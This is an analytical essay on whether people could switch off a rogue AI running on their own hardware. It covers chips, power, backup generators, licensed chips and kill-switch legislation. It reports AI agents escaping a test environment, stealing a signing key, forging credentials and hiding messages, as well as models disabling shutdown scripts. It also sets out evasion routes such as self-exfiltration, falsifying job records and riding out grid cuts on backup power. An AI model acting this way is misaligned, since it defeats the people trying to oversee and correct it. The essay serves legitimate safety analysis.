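# An AI Attacker That Runs on Its Defenders' Own Hardware and Power

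## What does an AI attacker need from the people it attacks?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of its developers and operators and outside their control. Writers often use the language of war to describe efforts to stop one, calling the AI the attacker and the people and institutions opposing it the defenders. At first, the AI would run on computers in a building that belongs to one of the defenders, use electricity from a grid the defenders operate, and rely on the defenders' technicians to replace failed parts. An army, by contrast, usually has its own depots, fuel and power stations in its own territory, and its enemy must fight to reach them.

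People draw two opposite conclusions from this. One is that the defenders can stop the attacker, because whoever owns the building can cut the power to the machines it runs on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a plan for responding to an AI that has escaped control, makes the more general argument that people do not have to outsmart a superior machine if they build their defenses on physical and mathematical limits it cannot get around. The need for electricity is the most obvious of those limits.

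The other conclusion is that the attacker starts with working access to the defenders' machines, where it sits among their own programs and data and they may not notice it. It also shares computing facilities and power with them. A large data center runs many customers' work side by side and draws power from the same grid as the local hospital. To cut the attacker off, the defenders must find it and then switch off something of their own. Gruetzemacher expects that a widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure would disrupt medical, food and water supplies for billions of people.

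The two views can both be right, since one concerns what the defenders could do if they acted and the other concerns whether they would notice in time and accept the consequences of acting. The standard definition of the danger contains a similar distinction. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose wording Gruetzemacher adopts, defines "loss of control" as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. If the switch works, regaining control should be costly rather than impossible in most cases. How many depends on which machines the AI runs on, who owns them, and how long it could last without each of the things they supply.

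The idea of the off switch is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing asked where people would be if machines came to think more intelligently than they do. He said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would still "feel greatly humbled" as a species. Turing mentioned the idea only in making a point about human pride, and did not go on to ask who would turn off the power or how that person would recognize the moment.

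Earlier in the same talk, Turing explained a principle that makes the switch less secure. Digital computers are universal, meaning that one with enough storage and speed, and the right program, can do the work of any other calculating machine. A program is therefore not tied to the machine it runs on. In 1951 this made little difference to control. Turing estimated that a program that imitated a human brain would need a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, and nobody had one such machine, let alone a second to move the program to.

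### Weights, chips and data centers

A modern AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Its developer sets these weights through training, in which a program runs the model on enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the output. After training, anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model to produce output, which is called inference. Many current systems are agents, in which a surrounding program passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, returns the results to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task is done.

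Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying and adding long arrays of numbers. Developers do this on AI chips, processors that perform many of these operations at once. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, launched at $34,000. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Most public figures on AI hardware come from Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps public databases on the subject. Because chips differ in speed, it adds them up in "H100-equivalents", so a chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3.

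The chips are in data centers. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings near each other (as a rule of thumb, within 10 km) that hold hardware specialized for AI and share an owner or operator. An AI's host is the owner or operator of the machines it runs on, which is often a different company from the one that developed the model.

Training an AI takes far more of this hardware than running it does. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of a top open model, which its developer publishes, take up about 1 terabyte. They fit on a portable drive and can be copied in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second.

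How much electricity an AI attacker needs depends on how many chips it uses. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole data center draws roughly twice as much as its chips. A training cluster of 100,000 chips would then need some 200 megawatts, which any grid operator would notice. Twenty chips, a generous allowance for running one copy of a large model, would need about 40 kilowatts, roughly the average use of thirty American homes. Many ordinary commercial buildings can supply that.

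Twenty chips keep one installation of the model running, but they don't give it the capacity of a leading developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025, and reports that about half of OpenAI's computing that year went to inference for around one billion users. Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer on each problem, which takes more hardware. An AI therefore needs very little hardware to keep running, but it needs data centers to do the work of a large organization or train a better successor. Barnett adds that the sharp divide between training and inference is a feature of present methods and could blur.

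### Five supplies and how long an AI could do without them

Gruetzemacher lists five "survival dependencies", the kinds of infrastructure an advanced AI needs to function at global scale: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production, and the generation and distribution of power. Some of them, he writes, would be enough on their own for survival at a local or regional scale. He ranks them roughly by how much people would harm themselves by shutting each one down, from data centers (least) to power (most). Whether defenders can use the AI's dependence against it also depends on how soon each loss would stop it, and ranking by speed gives a different order.

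An AI attacker running on its defenders' hardware needs their electricity. Cutting all power to a site stops its computing within seconds, unless batteries or generators take over. Utilities and grid operators control the supply up to the fence, and the host controls it inside. A host can therefore disconnect its own building without cutting power to the rest of the city, which Gruetzemacher puts in the mildest of three classes of response. If the defenders don't know which buildings the attacker is using, they can only black out whole regions. He puts this in the most severe class, which he would reserve for cases where the alternative is the end of human control.

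A site that draws as much power as a city could not secretly switch to another source of that size, whereas a cluster of twenty chips could run on a diesel generator. Gruetzemacher also wants all large-scale energy generation and distribution to keep a physical means of rapid shutdown that people control and that no intruder can bypass through software alone. He presents this as a condition that security engineers still have to meet, so we can't assume that such a shutdown would be available.

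A data center's host can cut off an AI just as quickly by stopping the servers or closing the account it runs under, without touching the power supply. The difficulty is that the AI could run in many other places. In late 2025 the leading AI developers were using only part of the world's AI hardware, and Epoch AI points to "a lot of AI compute" that they don't control. Some of it is in clouds that rent to anyone who pays. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that measures against data centers assume the AI depends on machines the authorities can reach, and that a capable adversary might have spread to consumer devices or other systems that nobody considers critical.

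A network cut works differently because it leaves the chips running. An AI on a disconnected site can keep computing, but it can no longer send messages, move money, break into other systems or copy itself elsewhere. In incident response, this is called containment, which means stopping a rogue AI from acting or spreading, even if copies remain. Eradication means removing every copy, including inactive ones. Gruetzemacher accepts containment as a first result, even though the AI survives, but warns that defenders will be back where they started if they restore the network before dealing with the AI. A network cut quickly stops the computation itself only when a single model is split across machines at several sites, because no part can produce anything alone.

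A host controls the network inside its own building. Many internet providers and cable owners in different countries control the rest, and traffic that one of them blocks can often take another route. Gruetzemacher, following an analysis by Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND, thinks a complete shutdown of the global network would be particularly difficult. He thinks a partial shutdown would still disrupt a rogue AI, though copies would probably keep spreading.

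Production is the slowest of the five to take effect and the hardest to replace. The clearest example is the supply of new chips. Nearly all leading AI chips come from TSMC's factories, most of which are in Taiwan. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory that goes into those chips, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the finest structures. A rogue AI could hardly build a rival to this supply chain in secret. CNAS (2026), a Washington security policy think tank, notes that even existing manufacturers need years to add capacity, and Barnett observes that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature. Huawei's separate supply chain in China, the main alternative to TSMC today, supplied roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power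 as Nvidia in 2026.

Yet if TSMC stopped work tomorrow, every chip already installed would keep running. AI hardware generally lasts several years, though specialists dispute the exact figure. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model that a developer trained on it. That interval reflects competition from newer chips more than wear, so a chip that is out of date for frontier training may still run an existing model for a long time. The stock also keeps growing. The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. A cutoff in chip supply would leave the attacker with a very large inventory, and it would hurt the defenders just as quickly because they use the same chips.

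Robots are the odd item on the list because the AI models in today's data centers could run much as they do now without them. People install the servers, replace failed parts and repair the cooling. Gruetzemacher includes robots because an AI that meant to operate worldwide without people would need another way to do physical work. Robots' owners and manufacturers control them now, and he proposes to keep it that way by designing robots that stop unless they periodically receive cryptographic authorization from infrastructure under human control. The check would be in the hardware or firmware, where other software cannot override it.

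Until robots can do this work, human labor replaces them among the attacker's five needs, and it is the one that defenders supply most directly. If the attacker lost this labor, the effects would appear gradually, as parts failed and nobody replaced them. The attacker could replace one technician with another, who would not need to know what the machines were running. AI systems would be self-sufficient if they could keep their own hardware, power and supply chains going without people.

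Of the five supplies, the ones defenders can cut within seconds, power and machines at a particular site, are also the ones a small AI can most easily find elsewhere. It cannot find new chips elsewhere, but those would take years to run short. Switching off a site therefore works best against an AI that is too large to move.

### Who holds the hardware

An AI of that size can run in few places because a handful of companies own most of the machines. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers have sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

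OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known developers, are missing from the list because they own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. SpaceXAI has its own data centers, but its parent company now rents out part of that capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. The people who understand a model and watch its behavior therefore often work for one company, while the people who can shut off the hardware work for another, possibly a competitor.

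The hardware is also bunched together geographically. In late November 2026 the five largest AI data centers, by Epoch AI's estimates, were these:

| Site | Owner | Power for computing (megawatts) | Capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
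| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The power figures cover only the computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent. The city of San Diego, with more than a million people, draws about 800 megawatts on average, and the machines at Memphis can draw about one and a half times as much. Epoch AI tracks 99 sites, which have a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for computing and 20.4 gigawatts in total. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. The five sites in the table account for 28 percent of the 99 sites' power capacity for computing. Sites typically consume 60 to 80 percent of their capacity.

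These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about four in five of them within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They also go out of date fast. The ranking, dated 6 November, had Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts. Since mid-2024 the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months, and Microsoft plans to reach about 2,263 megawatts at a site in Wisconsin in 2028.

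AI computing capacity is even more concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the capacity added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Only 32 countries host the kind of data centers that advanced AI development needs, and more than 150 have none, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

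This mostly helps the defenders. One government has legal authority over most of the world's AI hardware, a few companies run it, and the largest sites are visible from space. If a rogue AI needed a million chips, the defenders could list the sites where it might be running.

A list of the world's big data centers is much less help against an AI that needs only twenty chips. In September 2026, when the tracking covered 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated their share of global AI computing capacity at 44 percent. Much of the rest was presumably in sites below about 100 megawatts, which Epoch AI finds harder to locate. Some chips have left the official records altogether. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. At twenty chips per copy, even the lowest figure would be enough to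 run more than 14,000 copies of a large model. Nobody has shown that a rogue AI could get hold of such chips, but if it did, a list of big data centers would not help to find it. Barnett points out that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, even though the American share remains large. If a copy were running in a country that declined to help, the defenders would have to choose between persuading that country and violating its sovereignty.

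### Three situations

What the defenders can do with all this depends on where the AI is running and on who keeps the machines going.

In the simplest case, the AI runs only on machines that its developer owns or rents. It may still be out of control there, because a rogue deployment, meaning a set of AI agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission, can use the chips in the developer's own data center. But every machine has a known host with a reason to cooperate, and turning off a limited number of machines would stop the AI, if the right people find out and act. Even in this case there is more than one file to account for, because, as Barnett notes, ordinary training spreads many instances of the weights over different hardware and saves numerous intermediate versions.

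Defenders have a harder task when the AI is also running on machines elsewhere. It can get there by self-exfiltration, which means copying its own weights from its developer's systems to machines the developer does not control. It may then set up working copies on further machines without human help, which is called self-replication and which researchers have begun to test. Distributed hosting means running an AI across many separate machines or sites, either as full copies or as one model split into parts. Each new host is another party the defenders must find and persuade or compel to stop running it. They cannot be sure they have reached the last one because, according to Barnett, nobody has solved how to prove that all copies of a model are gone.

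Gruetzemacher places what he calls the self-exfiltration window between these two cases. It is a short phase in which a highly capable AI has become independent but has not yet built up spare infrastructure, so it still depends on chips and connections that the defenders can identify. He does not say how long the phase would last. If a copy takes two hours to transfer and twenty chips to run, the phase could end before the defenders have met to discuss it, although finding and paying for those chips while staying unnoticed would probably take longer than the transfer.

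In the third case, the AI no longer needs human upkeep. Until then, some of the defenders or their neighbors are still repairing its machines and making its chips, and they can in principle stop. Afterwards, withholding labor or parts achieves nothing, and the defenders would have to take or destroy infrastructure that the AI maintains itself, as human armies usually have to do when they fight each other. An AI can be well into the second case and still far from the third. Copies on rented servers in a dozen countries would still rely on local technicians and deliveries from Taiwan, even if none of the people involved knew they were keeping an AI running.

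## What has to go right for a shutdown to work?

An off switch works best while the AI still runs only in known data centers whose operators want to stop it. Even then, defenders must do five things in order: notice the problem in time, identify the system responsible, find every copy of it, cut those copies off by a route the AI does not control, and keep them off. Most discussion of AI "kill switches" covers only the fourth step, but if any step fails, the AI keeps running or comes back.

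### Noticing the problem and finding its source

OpenAI published its emergency procedure in August 2026, a month after its own agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, meaning each word or piece of a word it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which check the model's actions and written reasoning for unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting such activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm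 is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, an engineer who gets an ambiguous alert at night pauses the model without first having to prove that it has gone rogue. But the two half hours add up to as much as an hour, and an AI could copy a terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues as the end goal. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company told two members of Congress in September that its engineers were building such a system.

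Monitors help only where someone runs them. Before July, OpenAI had them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations where the trouble began. OpenAI later found that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had by then used hindsight to improve how well its monitors caught the kinds of behavior involved, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar incident. OpenAI now requires monitoring for every evaluation and reinforcement-learning run in which its more capable models use tools. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity being monitored.

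A test at Anthropic was less reassuring. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the company ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time, but 20 of them went undetected in all ten runs. These figures come from a risk report on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the attacks were designed to be hard to catch, but a rogue AI that wanted to stay hidden would presumably choose such attacks too.

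An alarm also has to reach someone who can understand and act on it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents getting forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what that access meant. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on which teams must respond and who can stop a run.

The responders then have to work out which models are involved and where they are running. Two different OpenAI models took part in the July events, so stopping every run of the main one would have left agents running on the other. A data center's host normally finds a program through the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines and records what is running where. That record is useful only if the AI cannot change it, and an AI with administrator rights could run a job under another user's name or delete the entry. Power meters and network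 equipment give an independent check, since busy chips draw electricity whatever the job list shows. But busy chips are normal in a data center full of paying customers, and a meter reading does not show which model is running.

Defenders who can't trust their list can stop everything and readmit programs one at a time. OpenAI did a version of this after the July incident, pausing its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume, and a significant number were still paused in mid-August. Checking every program is slower than searching for the AI, but defenders don't need to know in advance where it is running.

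Defenders have to search for files as well as running programs, because ending a program leaves the model's weights on disk, where anyone with access can use them to run the model again. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model involved, but this works only for copies whose location the defenders know, and an AI may have left inactive copies elsewhere.

### From a single process to a whole region

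The narrowest way to cut off an AI is to stop a process, by telling the operating system to end one program or the scheduler to cancel one job. This takes seconds and harms nobody else, but the AI's other copies keep running, and so do any programs it has started under other names.

Revoking credentials goes a little further. An agent needs passwords, keys or access tokens to read a database, send a message or rent a server. Without them it can still compute, but it cannot do much with the results. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that works this way. According to Axios, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that depends on the operator knowing about every credential the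 agent has. In July, OpenAI's agents stole a signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials.

Isolating the network contains an AI regardless of its credentials, as long as the defenders control the equipment used to isolate it. They can also take broader measures, such as powering down a building or, in the extreme case, disconnecting a region from the grid. Broader measures require less knowledge of where the AI is but stop more of the defenders' own work.

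Another weakness of the narrow measures is that they usually run as software on the same machines as the AI, which may be able to interfere with them. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether models would do this. They gave a model a series of simple math problems and access to a computer's command line. Partway through, a message warned that a script would shut the computer down when the model asked for another problem. The script was an ordinary file that the model could edit.

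In an early round of 100 runs per condition, OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown script 79 times when its instructions did not mention allowing a shutdown. When the instructions told it to allow one, it still disabled the script seven times. The full study added newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and the sabotage rate reached 97 percent in some conditions. The wording of the instructions made a large difference, and models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their standing rules.

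In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed the interpretation, arguing that the models had received two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, and had picked one. When they reran the test with a prompt that gave accepting shutdown priority, all the models they tried, including o3, complied every time. Palisade Research acknowledged the conflict and tried clearer prompts. One told the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not completed the task, and another wrote the shutdown message into the instructions as an explicit exception. The models interfered less often, but some, including o3 and Grok 4, still tampered with the script in some runs.

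DeepMind's reading seems right for much of the behavior, and the experiments are weak evidence that these models had survival as a goal. But the designer of a shutdown switch has to worry about what a model does to it, whatever the reason. A model whose only goal is to finish its math problems can still delete a shutdown script that would interrupt it. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be more obedient or better at tampering. Neither kind could reach a circuit breaker in a locked room, provided no computer on the network can close it again.

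### Why cutting the grid supply may not stop the computers

A physical breaker still has to be in the right place, because data centers can switch themselves to backup power. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt power line in the Virginia area that Dominion Energy serves. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, causing six sharp voltage dips in 82 seconds, the longest lasting 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centers, dropped off the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, investigated. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that the data centers' own controls, not utility equipment, had disconnected this demand by moving the sites to backup power.

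When the voltage drops, batteries take over at once and carry the site through a brief disturbance or, in a real outage, until a generator starts. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, with a clutch that connects it to a diesel engine. Many sites also count disturbances and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, switch to backup until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 of the 1,500 megawatts left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours. Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that a data center goes on computing through such an event without losing a single transaction.

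It happened again on a larger scale on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia, reports that about 3,800 megawatts of data center demand moved to backup power without warning after a single line failed. This was nearly 4 percent of the demand PJM was serving at the time.

A utility that opened the breaker to a rogue AI's data center would set off the same sequence. The AI would keep running until the generators ran out of fuel, and it would know that the defenders were trying to stop it. To stop the computing, someone who works for the host also has to shut off the backup supply or disconnect the servers from it. NERC puts the usual size of a central battery system at 2 to 5 megawatts, so a 1,000-megawatt site that used only these would have between 200 and 500 to disconnect. If it used the smaller units that fit in individual server racks, at 3 to 4 kilowatts each, it would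 have at least 250,000. A host that has prepared for this can presumably switch them off in large groups. A host that hasn't would have to rely on its control software, which an AI with administrator rights would target first.

Some sites don't back up their whole load, and chips without backup stop as soon as grid power is cut. Others have a power plant next door and may need little from the grid, so opening the utility's breaker has less effect, or none. Regulators can still attach conditions to such sites. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) reports that Texas required the data center to cut its consumption quickly in grid emergencies.

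Texas has also legislated on when a grid operator may disconnect a data center. *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in 2025, gives the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, two relevant powers. One applies during "firm load shed", when electricity is so short that the operator orders utilities to cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. Utilities must have a procedure, and install any equipment it needs, for cutting the consumption of customers that take power directly from the high-voltage network. The requirement covers only customers that connected after 31 December 2025 and exempts critical gas facilities and certain critical industrial users.

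ERCOT can use its other authority earlier in an emergency, once it has called on nearly all the reserves available through the market. It can then have utilities require large customers with enough on-site backup to either reduce their demand or run their own generators. Large customers are normally those of 75 megawatts or more, and their backup must be able to cover at least half of the site's demand. Both options help the grid equally, but a data center that switches to its generators can keep running the AI that someone is trying to stop.

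Both powers are for electricity shortages. S.B. 6 does not authorize anyone to disconnect a data center because of what its computers are doing, so an order against a rogue AI would need some other legal basis. The law would still help people carry out such an order, because new sites will have the switching equipment in place and large customers must disclose their backup generators to the utility, which passes the information to ERCOT. Texas regulators adopted their detailed connection standards in September 2026, and these were softer than the ones they had first proposed, according to DiGangi (2026), *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*.

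In July 2026, federal regulators ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for data centers, and PJM expects the 2027 phase to include rules on staying connected through brief disturbances. Such rules would prevent sudden drops in demand like those in Virginia, but they would not stop a data center from switching to its generators when grid power is actually lost.

### Chips that need permission to run

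Defenders can use a power switch only if they can find and reach the machines. A chip that stops working unless it regularly receives permission would not depend on this. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had up-to-date software and, where the rules required it, a current license from the manufacturer or a regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which each license unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows until the operator gets another license.

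In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes a more robust design that scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling a simple operation the chip cannot do without. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. The circuit then checks the signature and adds to a stored allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the circuit blocks the operation it controls. Because each license is tied to a new random number, nobody can reuse it. An attacker with tools for altering chips would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about half a percent of an H100.

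Petrie's reason for making permission expire is that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places that may be shielded and offline. With expiring licenses, the defenders could stop issuing new ones and wait, without having to find each machine. They would still have to notice the problem and decide which chips to refuse. An AI inside its developer's data center runs on chips with valid licenses, next to others doing legitimate work, and if the defenders can't tell them apart, they have to refuse them all. Licenses would also make cutting off a site's network more effective, because the chips there would stop once their allowance ran out.

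The technology is only partly ready. When CNAS wrote in January 2024, chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features, but commercial versions were not built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access. CNAS estimated that leading firms could fix this in 18 months to four years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that a firmware update could possibly add licenses to existing chips, but that these would be very unlikely to hold against a state. That would be the only option for the millions of AI chips already installed. Petrie's circuits, which would have to be built into future chips, are meant to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, whereas a rogue AI with human helpers might be trying to unlock only twenty.

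Congress has been debating a more modest requirement. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. Verification could involve inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association said the mandates might be infeasible. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. In November 2026 the bill was a candidate for the annual defense bill. Knowing where chips are would help defenders find copies of an AI, but it would not stop a chip from running.

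The main objection to any remote switch is that someone can attack it. A thief who stole the authority's secret keys could issue unlimited licenses, making the switch worthless. A saboteur who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable every chip that depended on them. Anyone who cut the connection between the chips and the authority would stop license renewals. To guard against these attacks, Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys, keeping backups in different places, and issuing licenses that last for days so that there is time to repair a broken connection.

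If licenses last for days, an AI can keep running for days after the defenders stop renewing them. A rogue AI that runs on licensed chips would have good reason to steal the licensing keys but little reason to destroy them, since that would shut it down. Destruction is a bigger worry with a hostile state, or with an AI that already has unlicensed chips elsewhere.

### Automatic breakers and deliberate escalation

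Someone has to decide how far to go, and Gruetzemacher sorts the responses into three classes by their effect on infrastructure. Class 0 covers local measures, from closer monitoring and isolating particular systems to closing a single facility. Class 1 interferes with infrastructure on a larger scale, for example by closing cloud regions or breaking up networks. Class 2 is the emergency shutdown of power and production. He suggests that defenders move to a higher class when the damage from the AI is roughly as large as the damage the response would do. He also expects a big jump after the first data center, because an AI that has spread beyond one site has probably reached many more than two or three.

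He then distinguishes two ways to trigger a response. A circuit breaker acts automatically when a measurement crosses a limit, and people can reset it quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have automatic emergency shutdowns. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, such as a runaway interaction between many AI systems, because the problem tends to end once the systems are separated. For an AI that is working against people, he recommends deliberate escalation, because an adversary adapts and a breaker that resets quickly would give it another chance. Officials authorize each step, with higher-level approval for more severe ones, and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

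People who receive an alert may not know which kind of incident they have. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework doesn't cover how to tell, and that some incidents could move faster than people can decide. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a reasonable compromise for a single company. It works like a breaker with a short delay, and pausing an evaluation does so little harm that nobody has to determine the AI's intentions first. The same approach would be reckless for a regional blackout, where a false alarm could kill people. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, though he is open to ones with extreme thresholds in case an AI has disabled the people who would give the order.

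His rule for the breakers is that a compromised one should default to disconnection, so that if an AI tampers with it, the systems behind it go off and stay off. A licensed chip follows this principle because it stops when it receives no signal. Today's data centers are instead built to stay on. Their owners have spent heavily on batteries and generators to keep them running when the power supply fails, which also keeps any AI there running.

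Steps beyond a company's own machines also need legal authority, which governments are only starting to create. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend. This broad definition does not require proof that the AI is hostile. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to make a company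 recall a general-purpose model or stop offering it in the EU. Such an order would bind the company but would not affect a copy outside its control.

Turning an AI off also doesn't guarantee that it stays off. Gruetzemacher proposes restarting data centers in a "safe mode" for diagnosis, and requiring two people to authenticate themselves physically before large power systems come back on. OpenAI had a small version of this problem in July. On 5 July, it began responding to what it thought was an ordinary security incident. It removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service that its agents had been using as an unauthorized message board. By 8 July, the rebuilt service was ready and the agents had found another way to post messages on it. OpenAI had removed the messages before it understood why they were there, and had then restarted the evaluations.

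### Multiplying the chances

A rough calculation shows how much the steps matter together. Suppose the defenders have a 0.9 chance of noticing in time, a 0.8 chance of identifying the AI and finding all its copies, a 0.95 chance of cutting them off and a 0.9 chance of keeping them off. These numbers are invented for illustration. If each is the chance of success given that the earlier steps worked, the chance that the whole shutdown works is

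0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.62.

Each step looks likely to succeed by itself, but the whole shutdown fails more than one time in three. If the chance of finding all copies falls to 0.3, the shutdown's chance of success drops to about 0.23. A perfect switch, with a reliability of 1 instead of 0.95, would raise the chance of success only to 0.65 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. Always finding every copy, with the switch still at 0.95, would raise it to 0.77.

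Separate estimates of the four chances, taken from different tests or past incidents, can't simply be multiplied, because the same causes can affect several steps. An AI that has taken over an administrator's account can hide from the monitors, falsify the job list and reverse the shutdown command. If the defenders notice the AI late, it has had time to make more copies, which makes it harder to find them all, and a missed copy is the most likely reason for the AI to come back. A weak or clumsy AI, however, would probably fail to get past any of these steps.

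To see what difference this makes, suppose that half of all incidents involve a weak AI and half a capable one, with the same average chances as before:

| Step | Average | Weak AI | Capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice in time | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Identify it and find all copies | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Cut it off | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Keep it off | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| All four multiplied | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

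The defenders would now succeed in about 66 percent of incidents, slightly more than the 62 percent calculated by multiplying the averages. But most of those successes would be against the weak AI, and the defenders would fail against the capable one more than half the time. A developer that had practiced only on weak systems would see its procedure work 94 percent of the time and could easily conclude that it was ready for capable ones.

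## What does the attacker gain by starting inside?

A capable AI could interfere with several steps of a shutdown because it starts on the machines people would use to carry them out. A human hacker who wants to take over a data center has to break in, avoid the people who work there, and pay for equipment. An agent that a company already runs skips most of this.

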